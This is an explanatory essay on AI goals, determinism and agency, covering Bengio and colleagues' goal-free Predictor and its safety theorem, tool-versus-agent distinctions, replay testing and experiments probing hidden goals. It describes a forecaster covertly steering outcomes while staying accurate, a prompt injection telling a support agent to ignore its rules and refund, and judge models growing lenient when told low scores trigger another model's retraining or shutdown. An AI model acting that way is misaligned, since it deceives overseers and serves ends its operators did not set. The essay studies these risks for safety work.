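None of these computations depends on how a program picks the next token, because the program picks it only after the network has computed the logits. The "rabbit" features become active at the line break, before the program picks the first word of the new line. They would have been active whether the program then took the top token, drew one at random or threw the logits away.

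If sampling starts the line with "A" instead of "His", the later calculations begin from a different text. But the information about "rabbit" at the line break is still available to them, and each calculation is still the same function of the text so far.

Lindsey and colleagues took the most likely token at each step to produce the original couplet, then sampled 500 lines to estimate how often each intervention led to a particular last word. Sandmann and colleagues had each layer of the chess network play games, sometimes always choosing its top move and sometimes sampling at temperature 1. Either way, playing strength grew in roughly the same three phases from the first layer to the last.

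Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove a goal from a call, because a goal may have given the top token its high score.

### Could it all be prediction?

A sceptic can accept all of this evidence and still deny that the model wants anything. A model has to represent people's goals to predict what they will write, but it doesn't have to share those goals, just as a historian can predict Napoleon's next order without wanting to conquer Russia. Poets often choose a rhyme in advance, so a good predictor of poetry has to anticipate the rhyme too. During pretraining, the text already exists before the model predicts it, so the model can't make the next word easier to guess by influencing the writer. This training therefore doesn't reward steering.

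Leela's history supports this view. According to Jenner and colleagues, the network they studied learned from moves an earlier version chose with the help of search. Its training rewarded it for predicting those moves, not for winning its own games. It apparently learned to look ahead because doing so helped it predict the moves of a player that looks ahead.

But if we connect the same network to a chessboard and always play its top move, it will beat most people, and the aim of winning will explain its moves very well. The historian only predicts the orders, whereas the company sends the reply writer's predictions to customers. A call can therefore be shaped by a goal even if the model has no desires. The sceptic's argument is a good reason not to attribute desires to a model, but the refund offers will be equally generous whether or not the sceptic is right.

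The argument also applies only to models that learn purely by prediction. When developers reward a model for results, its own outputs do affect its score. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this may create more pressure to plan. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" during pretraining, the training text supplies the correct "an" and the model continues from there. But a model that learns from its own outputs has to continue from the wrong "a".

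### Designing a predictor without goals

If prediction doesn't require goals, developers may be able to build a powerful system that only predicts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories that explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. People could use it for research or as a guardrail that checks other AI systems' proposed actions.

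Even a forecast can influence events. For example, a published election forecast may change how people vote. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking what would happen if the Scientist AI didn't exist or had no effect, so that it can't make its own forecast come true.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turn the proposal into a more formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They are concerned about *implicit agency*, goal-directed behaviour that designers never specified and may be unable to detect from a system's stated outputs. Their design addresses each of the three sources of goals differently.

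To prevent imitation, Bengio and colleagues propose rewriting the training data. "The kettle arrived broken" would become "On 3 March, a customer wrote that the kettle arrived broken". The system, called the Predictor, would have to estimate separately the probability that the kettle was broken. It can then learn that customers plead and salespeople exaggerate without learning to do either. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for this rewriting but do not provide a finished algorithm.

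To prevent training from selecting for outcomes, they require it to be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that it must not favour one version of the Predictor over another because of what that version's answers cause once people use it. Training may score answers against a fixed set of old records, but not by how satisfied customers were afterwards. Nor may it choose between two trained versions by checking which one's forecasts came true in use. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the consequences of an action, but causing those consequences must not improve its score.

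Deliberately stated goals belong in the scaffold, the ordinary code that calls the Predictor and determines how its answers are used. Other people can read and audit goals written in that code, unlike goals hidden in a network's weights.

### Why accuracy alone isn't enough

Bengio and colleagues illustrate consequence-invariance with a self-fulfilling forecast. In a simplified version, a marker on a number line moves one step left or right each turn. The probability that it moves right equals whatever the Predictor announces, as long as that is between 25% and 75%, so every announcement in this range is exactly accurate.

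A Predictor could use this freedom to steer the marker. It could announce 75% whenever the marker is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above 5. The marker would then drift toward 5 from either side. Every forecast would still be accurate, so testing accuracy could not reveal the goal.

Consequence-invariance is defined by exchanging possible futures that were equally likely to begin with. Here, left and right are mirror images of each other, so a consequence-invariant Predictor has to treat them alike. Let b(z) be the announced probability of moving right from position z, minus one half. The requirement is

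b(−z) = −b(z)

If the Predictor pushes the marker right at −3, it must push it equally hard to the left at 3. Steering toward 5 breaks this rule because it means pushing right at both positions, but steering toward 0 satisfies it. The protection therefore depends on the symmetries of the situation, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it does not rule out a goal that mirroring leaves unchanged.

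An actual Predictor will make uneven mistakes, especially early in training, so it won't satisfy the rule exactly. The paper therefore requires only that the training process treat mirror-image Predictors alike.

### What the theorem bounds

The main theorem is about the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The designers choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A guardrail withholds any answer that, by the Predictor's own estimate, would raise the probability of this event too much. A Predictor is dangerous if using it with the guardrail would still raise the event's log odds by more than a chosen limit, compared with giving no answers.

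Sort all possible Predictors into groups with about the same training error. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, when the weights are still random. Let C be the largest factor by which training increases that share within a group. Then, at every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The bound holds because the dangerous share in each group starts at R or lower and grows by at most a factor of C, so the average over all groups can't exceed C × R.

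The hard part is showing that R and C are small. For R, Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and great harm results only if it misjudges 100 messages for each of 100 users. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 occurring would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

They stress that this number is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. This matters because errors often have a common cause. A Predictor that generally underestimates how persuasive chatbots are might misjudge most of the 10,000 messages for that reason. R could then be enormously larger than in the illustration.

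The argument for C is that consequence-invariant training does not directly favour dangerous Predictors. It could still favour them by accident, if they shared some feature that training rewards. The theorem simply assumes a limit on how much this happens. If R is one in a billion and C is a billion, the bound is 1, which rules nothing out.

Nobody can calculate R or C directly. Researchers could train many Predictors and search for dangerous ones with similar training error. Finding many would show that R or C is too large, but finding none wouldn't prove that both are small. The theorem also measures danger using the probabilities the available data support, so it doesn't protect against hazards the data don't reveal.

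The theorem is therefore most useful for stating what a safety case for such a system would have to establish. It has not yet established this for any real system.

### A disinterested part in an agentic system

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't prevent someone from using the Predictor as part of an agentic system. Suppose a program drafts ten replies to an angry customer, asks the Predictor how likely each one is to keep the customer, and sends the one with the highest probability. The Predictor's estimates may be completely honest, and nothing in its training favoured keeping customers, but the system as a whole still pursues that goal because the program uses it to choose the reply.

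Lu and Bengio describe a more careful arrangement. A scaffold might propose installing a software patch, and the Predictor would estimate how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service, or create a new weakness. Explicit limits would then determine whether the installation goes ahead, needs a person's approval, or stops. This makes the goal visible and gives people a chance to intervene. But the 2026 safety theorem doesn't cover agents built around the Predictor, deliberate misuse, or several Predictors working together.

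### Having no goals doesn't make answers foreseeable

Even if someone built a Predictor with no goals, its users still couldn't say in advance what it would answer. They would be asking it about things they don't know, such as whether a patch will interrupt a service.

The engineer can foresee that the answer will be a probability or a refusal and that, if the training worked, it won't be slanted toward a result the Predictor prefers. But the engineer can't tell from this whether the number will be 2% or 80%.

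A goal can make an answer easier to predict, as it did for the drive to the airport. If a model mainly tries to please, someone who asks whether their business plan is good can expect to hear "yes". An honest assessment might be "yes" or "no", and the person would have to know a good deal about the business to predict which.

The Predictor's target is another example of something deterministic but hard to predict. Once the designers fix their starting assumptions and the dataset, the laws of probability determine the correct answer to every question. But calculating these answers exactly is usually far beyond any computer, so the designers train a neural network to approximate them.

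### The safety argument doesn't rest on repeatable outputs

The paper defines the Predictor as a function that gives one number for each question and keeps no memory between questions. Determinism can't be what separates safe functions from dangerous ones, because the theorem compares *all* such functions, and the dangerous ones repeat their answers just as reliably as the safe ones.

According to Bengio and colleagues, keeping no memory helps a little because it makes it harder to carry out a strategy over many questions. A component without memory can still give different answers to the same question, just as a die has no memory but can land on a different number each time.

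The design also involves chance. For difficult questions, a second component can propose several random sets of relevant statements, and the system averages the resulting probabilities, so two runs could give slightly different answers to the same question. Training involves chance too, and Bengio and colleagues suggest that adding more noise to it might make a dangerous result less likely, though they haven't tested this.

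Their argument depends instead on what training rewards. If a company trains its reply writer with a reward for customer satisfaction and then runs it on a fully deterministic server, the same input will always produce the same output, but the weights will still have been shaped by that reward.

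## Does the division between deterministic tools and reasoning agents hold?

Engineers often divide AI components into deterministic tools and reasoning agents. A tool looks up an order or calculates a refund, and an agent decides which tools to use. A model trained with rewards to write replies and run on a deterministic server doesn't fit this division well, because it gives the same output for the same input, like a tool, but may pursue a result, like an agent. Published guidance doesn't settle such cases, because different documents base the division on different properties.

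### One line, drawn three ways

Anthropic's September 2025 guide *Writing effective tools for agents* treats ordinary software as deterministic, while an agent can respond differently from the same starting conditions. Its example of ordinary software is the function call getWeather("NYC"), which fetches New York's weather the same way every time. If a user asks an agent whether to bring an umbrella, the agent might call the weather tool, answer from general knowledge or first ask where the user is.

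The weather example works only if the weather itself counts as an input, because the same call can return "sunny" in the morning and "rain" in the afternoon.

The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* distinguishes tools from agents by their predictability and autonomy. It explains how the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to tools, fits together with the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard that lets agents work with each other. In its account, tools such as a calculator or a database query perform specific functions and are generally predictable, while agents reason, plan, keep track of longer tasks and can be less predictable.

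An essay from the technical publisher O'Reilly compares a tool to a vending machine and an agent to a concierge. A room-booking tool requires the room number, the times and the organiser, whereas a user can ask an agent for a room for a meeting tomorrow afternoon and the agent will ask for whatever is missing. The essay also calls the tool deterministic, mainly in the sense that it rejects any request in the wrong form. A tool that does this can still give different answers to the same valid request.

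All three criteria make a calculator a tool, but they disagree about less typical components.

| Component | By determinism | By predictability and autonomy | By type of request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Service that rolls a die | Agent | Unclear | Tool |
| Scripted chatbot that books dentist appointments | Tool | Unclear | Agent |
| Coding agent that repeats exactly | Tool | Agent | Agent |

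The dentist chatbot, O'Reilly's own example, asks for a date, then a time, then a name, so anyone who has the script can predict its next question. The essay still classifies it as an agent because it holds a conversation and has to remember the earlier answers. That is sensible advice for someone choosing an interface, but it doesn't mean the chatbot is unpredictable.

MCP lets developers label whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether it is safe to call again with the same arguments, and whether it deals with the outside world. None of these labels describes determinism or goals. A tool can be safe to call again without being deterministic, as with a clock that gives a different time at each reading.

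A blog post from the Model Context Protocol project (2026) explains that these labels are only hints, since a malicious server can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. The danger also depends on what else the agent can use. Even a fully deterministic tool for searching emails becomes risky if the same agent reads text from strangers and can send messages, because a stranger's text could trick the agent into sending private emails to an attacker.

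### The best case for the division

Code that contains no model has advantages. A reviewer can read the rule "reject any refund above the purchase price" and see what it does for every price, which nobody can do with billions of weights. If the code fails on a price of zero, it will usually fail on the next price of zero too, so a programmer can reproduce the fault, fix it and keep a test for it. The company can also give the order lookup read-only access, so it can't change an order whatever the agent requests.

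Salesforce has built a product around these advantages. In its Agent Script language, developers write fixed rules alongside instructions for a language model in the same file. In the company's earlier system, the model chose every action, so the same request could take different paths on different days. A bank or hospital that has to show an auditor that it followed a required procedure can't rely on such a system.

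Salesforce illustrates the new approach with a bank transfer. A variable called "validation_passed" starts as false. Ordinary code checks that the customer has given both accounts and a valid amount, that the amount is within the transfer limit, and that the account holds enough money. The transfer appears in the list of actions the model can choose only if every check passes and the variable is true. Until then, the model can't make the transfer, however hard the customer argues. Telling the model to wait in the prompt would be a weaker safeguard, because the model might not follow the instruction.

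The model still runs in this workflow. If the amount is over the limit, for example, it presents the alternatives and handles the customer's reply. So Salesforce divides the steps within a single agent into those that code controls and those that the model controls. This is a better version of the division because it guarantees that no transfer happens before the checks pass, though it doesn't guarantee that the model will explain a refusal correctly.

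Even the deterministic steps can surprise their developers. One block of code runs again after every action, so a counter in it doesn't count customer messages, though a developer might expect it to. Another block runs after the model has finished, unless the model shows the customer a result that carries a certain setting, in which case the system skips the block. A developer who put a final safety check there might not notice that it had been skipped until a customer got past it. Both rules are documented but easy to miss.

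Ordinary code isn't always deterministic either. Ryan Newton writes in *Practical Statically-checked Deterministic Parallelism* that once developers have dealt with the obvious causes, the main obstacle to reproducibility is unintended variation from parallel and concurrent computing. Suppose two programs read a refund budget of £100 at the same moment, and each approves a refund of £80. The company overspends by £60, but the fault disappears when a programmer runs the programs one after the other.

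The advantages also don't all come from determinism. For example, a developer can block payment access for a program that picks a joke at random as effectively as for a calculator.

### A tool can contain a model

Model Context Protocol's developer page *Sampling* gives the code for a tool called "summarize", which takes a text and returns one sentence. From the outside it looks deterministic, but it calls a language model to write the sentence.

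In the older design, the tool sent its prompt back to the program that had called it, and that program selected a model and ran the prompt on it. Since a revision in July 2026, tool developers have been advised to call a model provider directly. The calling program then has no part in the model call and may be unable to detect it.

A tool can contain an agent. OpenAI's *Tools*, Microsoft's *Agents as tools* and Google Cloud's *Agent as a tool* all describe ways for one agent to call another as a tool. In Microsoft's version, the outer agent calls the inner one as if it were an ordinary function, although the inner agent has its own instructions and tools. "Tool" therefore describes how other software uses a component, not whether the component repeats its outputs or pursues a goal.

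### An agent can be deterministic

Suppose an agent loop uses a deterministic model, and its tools always return the same result for the same request and the same records. Let h be the text so far and w the state of the company's records. Each step of the loop does the following:

action = model(h)

(result, new w) = tool(action, w)

new h = h + action + result

If two runs start with the same h and w, the model chooses the same first action. The tool then returns the same result and leaves the records in the same state, so the two runs also have the same h and w at the start of the second step. The same argument applies to every later step, so the runs are identical, including any plans, mistakes and refunds.

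This agent can still do everything that makes people call it an agent. It can look up the kettle order, find that the kettle is out of stock and offer a refund instead of a replacement. If the kettle were in stock, it would act differently because the records would be different.

Such agents exist in practice. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, found that a model on a local machine replayed exactly if it had a fixed seed and handled one request at a time. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, ran a small local model, Qwen 2.5 7B, eight times on each of 50 cases. For each case, it made the same decision and used the same tools in the same order every time. On a second task with the same settings, the runs matched in only 94% of cases, so asking for temperature 0 and a fixed seed wasn't enough to guarantee identical runs. Operators of larger models can use a deterministic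 server, which is somewhat slower.

The condition about records is usually harder to meet. Stock levels and order statuses change, so tomorrow's run will have different inputs even if nothing in the agent is random. A tester can freeze the tools' responses, but these won't help if the agent sends a query they don't cover.

### Repeating a run from its log

An agent's run can also repeat exactly without a deterministic model. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system that logs everything an agent does. When the agent calls a model, the system stores the reply with a hash of the entire request. If the same request comes up during a replay, the system returns the stored reply instead of calling the model.

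In Nakajima's demonstration, an agent researches three companies as possible investments. The run has 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and repeating it produces a byte-for-byte identical log. But the demonstration comes with recorded replies, so this shows that the surrounding program repeats and doesn't test whether the model does.

In a strict mode, the system compares each new event with the recorded one and reports the first difference. This catches, for example, code that reads the current time, which will have changed by the replay. Nakajima states that determinism here is a property of replaying an existing log, not of running the agent.

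Perhaps nobody could have predicted what the model would write about the first company. Once its reply is in the log, anyone who has the log can predict the replay perfectly because they already know the reply, but the model itself is as hard to predict as before.

A log also lets developers investigate mistakes by changing one step. In Shah's example, a support agent receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a confirmation. The mistake is the decision to refund, which comes just before the tool call that moves the money.

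Shah's method keeps everything before a chosen step fixed, has the model redo that step and all later ones many times, and counts the bad outcomes. Suppose the refund happens in 40% of runs if the model redoes the decision, but in all of them if it redoes only the tool call. The decision is then the last point where the run could have gone differently. Shah has checked the method on simulated agents with known causes, but not on real tools with side effects.

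This method needs a model whose decisions can vary when it repeats a step. A deterministic model would make the same decision every time, so a developer would have to force a different action or edit the text the model reads. Shah's software also allows both.

### What replay measures

Khatchadourian's study covers 2,957 runs of agents on two invented financial tasks. In one, the agent investigates a suspicious transaction and decides whether to escalate it, dismiss it or investigate further. In the other, it deals with faulty data, such as a negative price, and decides whether to fix, escalate or quarantine it. The table gives, for two of the models, the share of cases on which all runs agreed.

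| Task and model | Runs per case | Same decision | Same set of tools | Same tools in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions, Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| Transactions, GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Faulty data, Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| Faulty data, GPT-OSS 20B | 8 | 84% | 80% | 74% |

On the faulty data, Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its decision in 84% of cases but its sequence of tools in only 26%. In three of GPT-OSS's transaction cases, by contrast, the sequence of tools stayed the same in all eight runs while the decision changed. Whether an agent counts as repeatable therefore depends on whether one compares its decisions or its tool sequences.

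In one of the cases with a negative price, Claude Sonnet 4 chose quarantine in all three runs but called the tool that escalates the case to a person only in the first. Someone who compared only the decisions would have missed that difference.

The percentages also depend on the number of runs. Suppose an agent gives one label with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, independently each time. The probability that k runs all agree is

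0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

This is 73% for three runs and about 43% for eight, although the agent is the same.

On the faulty data, the score of 84% over eight runs therefore shows more consistency than the score of 84% over three. If every case were like the one in the formula, with only two possible labels, 84% agreement would mean that the more common label came up about 94% of the time over three runs, but about 98% over eight. At the 94% rate, Claude Sonnet 4 would give the same label in all eight runs on only about 63% of cases. Real cases differ, and some may never vary, so the true drop would probably be smaller.

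The records have other weaknesses. If the software couldn't find a decision in the agent's answer, it recorded the last option on the list, so some of the agreement may come from repeated failures to read the answer. The comparison covers the names of the tools but not the inputs the agent gave them. A model called Granite scored 100% on every measure of the transaction task without calling a tool in any run, so perfect repetition can be a sign that an agent isn't doing much.

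### Checking a result before it takes effect

In *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (October 2026), Mandl, Mandl and Häusl propose letting the model vary within a limited area and checking its result before anything else depends on it. They call this area and its check a Deterministic Envelope.

Before the run, developers list the properties that matter to later steps and the conditions a result must meet. If π(y) stands for the listed properties of a result y, two results count as equivalent when

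π(y) = π(y′)

They may differ in every other way. The model must not be able to change the conditions during the run.

In the paper's example, a coding agent adds a check for invalid bank account numbers to a payment program. Its work must meet seven conditions, including that the program rejects invalid numbers with a certain error code, that the existing tests still pass, and that the agent has not altered the tests for the new feature. In one run, the agent writes the check directly and passes. In a second, it uses an unapproved library and fails. In a third, it writes different code from the first run but also meets all seven conditions, so the two results count as equivalent.

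The example also doesn't specify whether the program should accept account numbers in lowercase letters, so one version might accept them and another reject them, and both would pass. Mandl and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't protect a property that nobody listed, and that another run may produce a different acceptable result. By the definition used here, then, the "deterministic" envelope isn't deterministic, because the result may vary even though the rule for accepting it stays fixed.

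The proposal is still useful because it replaces the division between kinds of component with one between suggested actions and actions that take effect. A deterministic program that pays refunds needs a check more urgently than an unpredictable model that only drafts replies. Mandl and colleagues recommend human approval or no model at all for actions that can't be undone and are hard to check. They also point out that a second model's checks can vary.

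They haven't tested the whole approach, but they cite Dhage's experiments on some of its parts. In those experiments, checking only the output had mixed effects on repeatability. Adding a check on the form of the agent's plan before it called any tools made most of the set-ups fully repeatable.

### First test: repeat identical emails

The company with the email sorter can test each property separately, without deciding whether the sorter is a tool or an agent. To test determinism, it could pick 200 emails, including many borderline ones, and send each one 20 times at quiet and busy hours, with the same instruction, model name and settings. It has to switch off its store of earlier labels first, or repeated emails could get a saved label instead of being sorted again.

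It should then compare the labels email by email, because totals can hide changes. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) examined a model that judges which of two other models gave the better answer. Rerunning the judge with nothing changed gave a different outcome on 21.2% of prompts, while the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. The two models it compared were almost equally good, so a sorter with mostly clear emails would probably change its labels less often.

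A single changed label shows that the sorter isn't deterministic for the inputs the company held fixed. It doesn't show whether the cause was sampling, other users' requests or a new version of the model. Better records help identify the cause. Meta (2026) describes a classifier that returns with each result the rule it matched, a trace of the decision and the versions involved, so that staff can replay and audit the decision later.

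If no label changes, the company has evidence that the labels for these emails are fairly stable, but not that they are correct.

### Second test: vary the emails against a specification

To test predictability, the company first needs to write down what the sorter should do. For example, the sorter might have to label a message "refund" if the customer asks for money back, "complaint" if the customer reports a problem without asking for money, and "other" in all other cases.

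The company then makes some edits that shouldn't change an email's label, such as replacing "broken" with "damaged" or adding a remark about the weather, and others that should, such as deleting the request for money. Someone has to check that each edited email deserves the expected label, a precaution that *How Well Do Decision Models Transfer to Vietnamese?* (2026) highlights in its review of such tests.

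The names of the labels need testing too. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) found that a label's name can outweigh its written definition, both in models built to choose from a fixed list and in ordinary language models. The company could rename its labels A, B and C while keeping the definitions. If many emails then change category, the sorter was relying on the names.

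In the same paper, one small model was hardly affected by the names, but only because it did no better than chance with any of them. The company should therefore check how often the sorter is right as well as how often its label stays the same.

If the sorter follows the specification on almost every edited email, a clerk who has read the specification can predict most labels for similar emails without running the model. This doesn't extend to kinds of email the company left out, such as those in Portuguese.

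A wrong label shows that the specification is a poor guide to how the sorter labels that email, but not that the sorter is unpredictable to everyone. If it always answers "other" when a customer mentions the weather, anyone who has noticed the pattern can predict the mistake. Some label changes may also have nothing to do with the edits. If 2% of labels change when the company resends identical emails, a similar rate after harmless edits is no evidence that the wording matters.

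### Third test: change what a label leads to

The company can look for a goal by changing only the consequences of the labels while keeping the emails and the definitions the same. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, did this with three models that judge whether another model's replies are safe. Each judge assessed the same 1,520 replies under four prompts, giving 18,240 judgements in total. One prompt mentioned no consequences. The other three each added a sentence saying that the judged model would be retrained if it scored low, permanently shut down if it scored low, or released to millions of users if it scored high.

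The added sentences mostly made the judges more lenient. The largest effect was on subtly harmful replies in one set of safety tests. A version of DeepSeek-R1 called 33.1% of these replies unsafe under the neutral prompt and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to release. The other two judges ran at temperature 0, and their rates for the same replies fell by 4.0 to 7.3 percentage points under all three added sentences. A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning found no mention of the consequences, so reading the reasoning wouldn't have revealed the effect.

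It is less clear that the judges had a goal. Gupta and colleagues expected the prospect of release to make the judges stricter, since a harmful model would reach more people. It usually made them more lenient, so the researchers suggest that training gave the judges a habit of avoiding conflict. But a judge that favoured the judged model would also be lenient in all three cases, since leniency would help that model avoid retraining or shutdown and get released. Or perhaps any extra sentence in the prompt makes these judges more lenient. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no prompt in which a low score would help the judged model, and none with an irrelevant sentence.

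The company can include both. Suppose it tests 100 borderline emails and gets these results:

| Sentence added to the prompt | Emails labelled "refund" |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Emails marked "complaint" wait a week for an answer | 55 |
| Emails marked "refund" wait a week for an answer | 26 |
| Emails marked "complaint" go into a blue folder | 41 |

The sorter chooses a category less often when that category means a delay, and the blue folder makes almost no difference. This would be good evidence that the sorter's choices depend on how soon customers get an answer. If all three sentences had raised the number to about 55, the company should instead suspect that the extra text was affecting the labels regardless of the consequences it described.

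The sorter might still produce this pattern without pursuing a goal if it read "complaints wait a week" as a hint that "complaint" is meant for less urgent emails, as a careful person might. To rule this out, the prompt should say that the definitions apply regardless of the delay. If the pattern persists, the goal could still have come from the prompt, from imitation or from training, and philosophers could still dispute whether the sorter has a goal of its own.

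If the labels don't change, the company has found no sign that the sorter pursues this particular goal when labelling these emails. The sorter might still favour some other result, such as pleasing whoever reads the labels, or it might fail to connect the delay with its own choice.

This test works on a deterministic sorter. The sorter always gives an email the same label under the same prompt, so the company needs to run each prompt only once per email and can be sure that any difference in labels comes from the added sentence.
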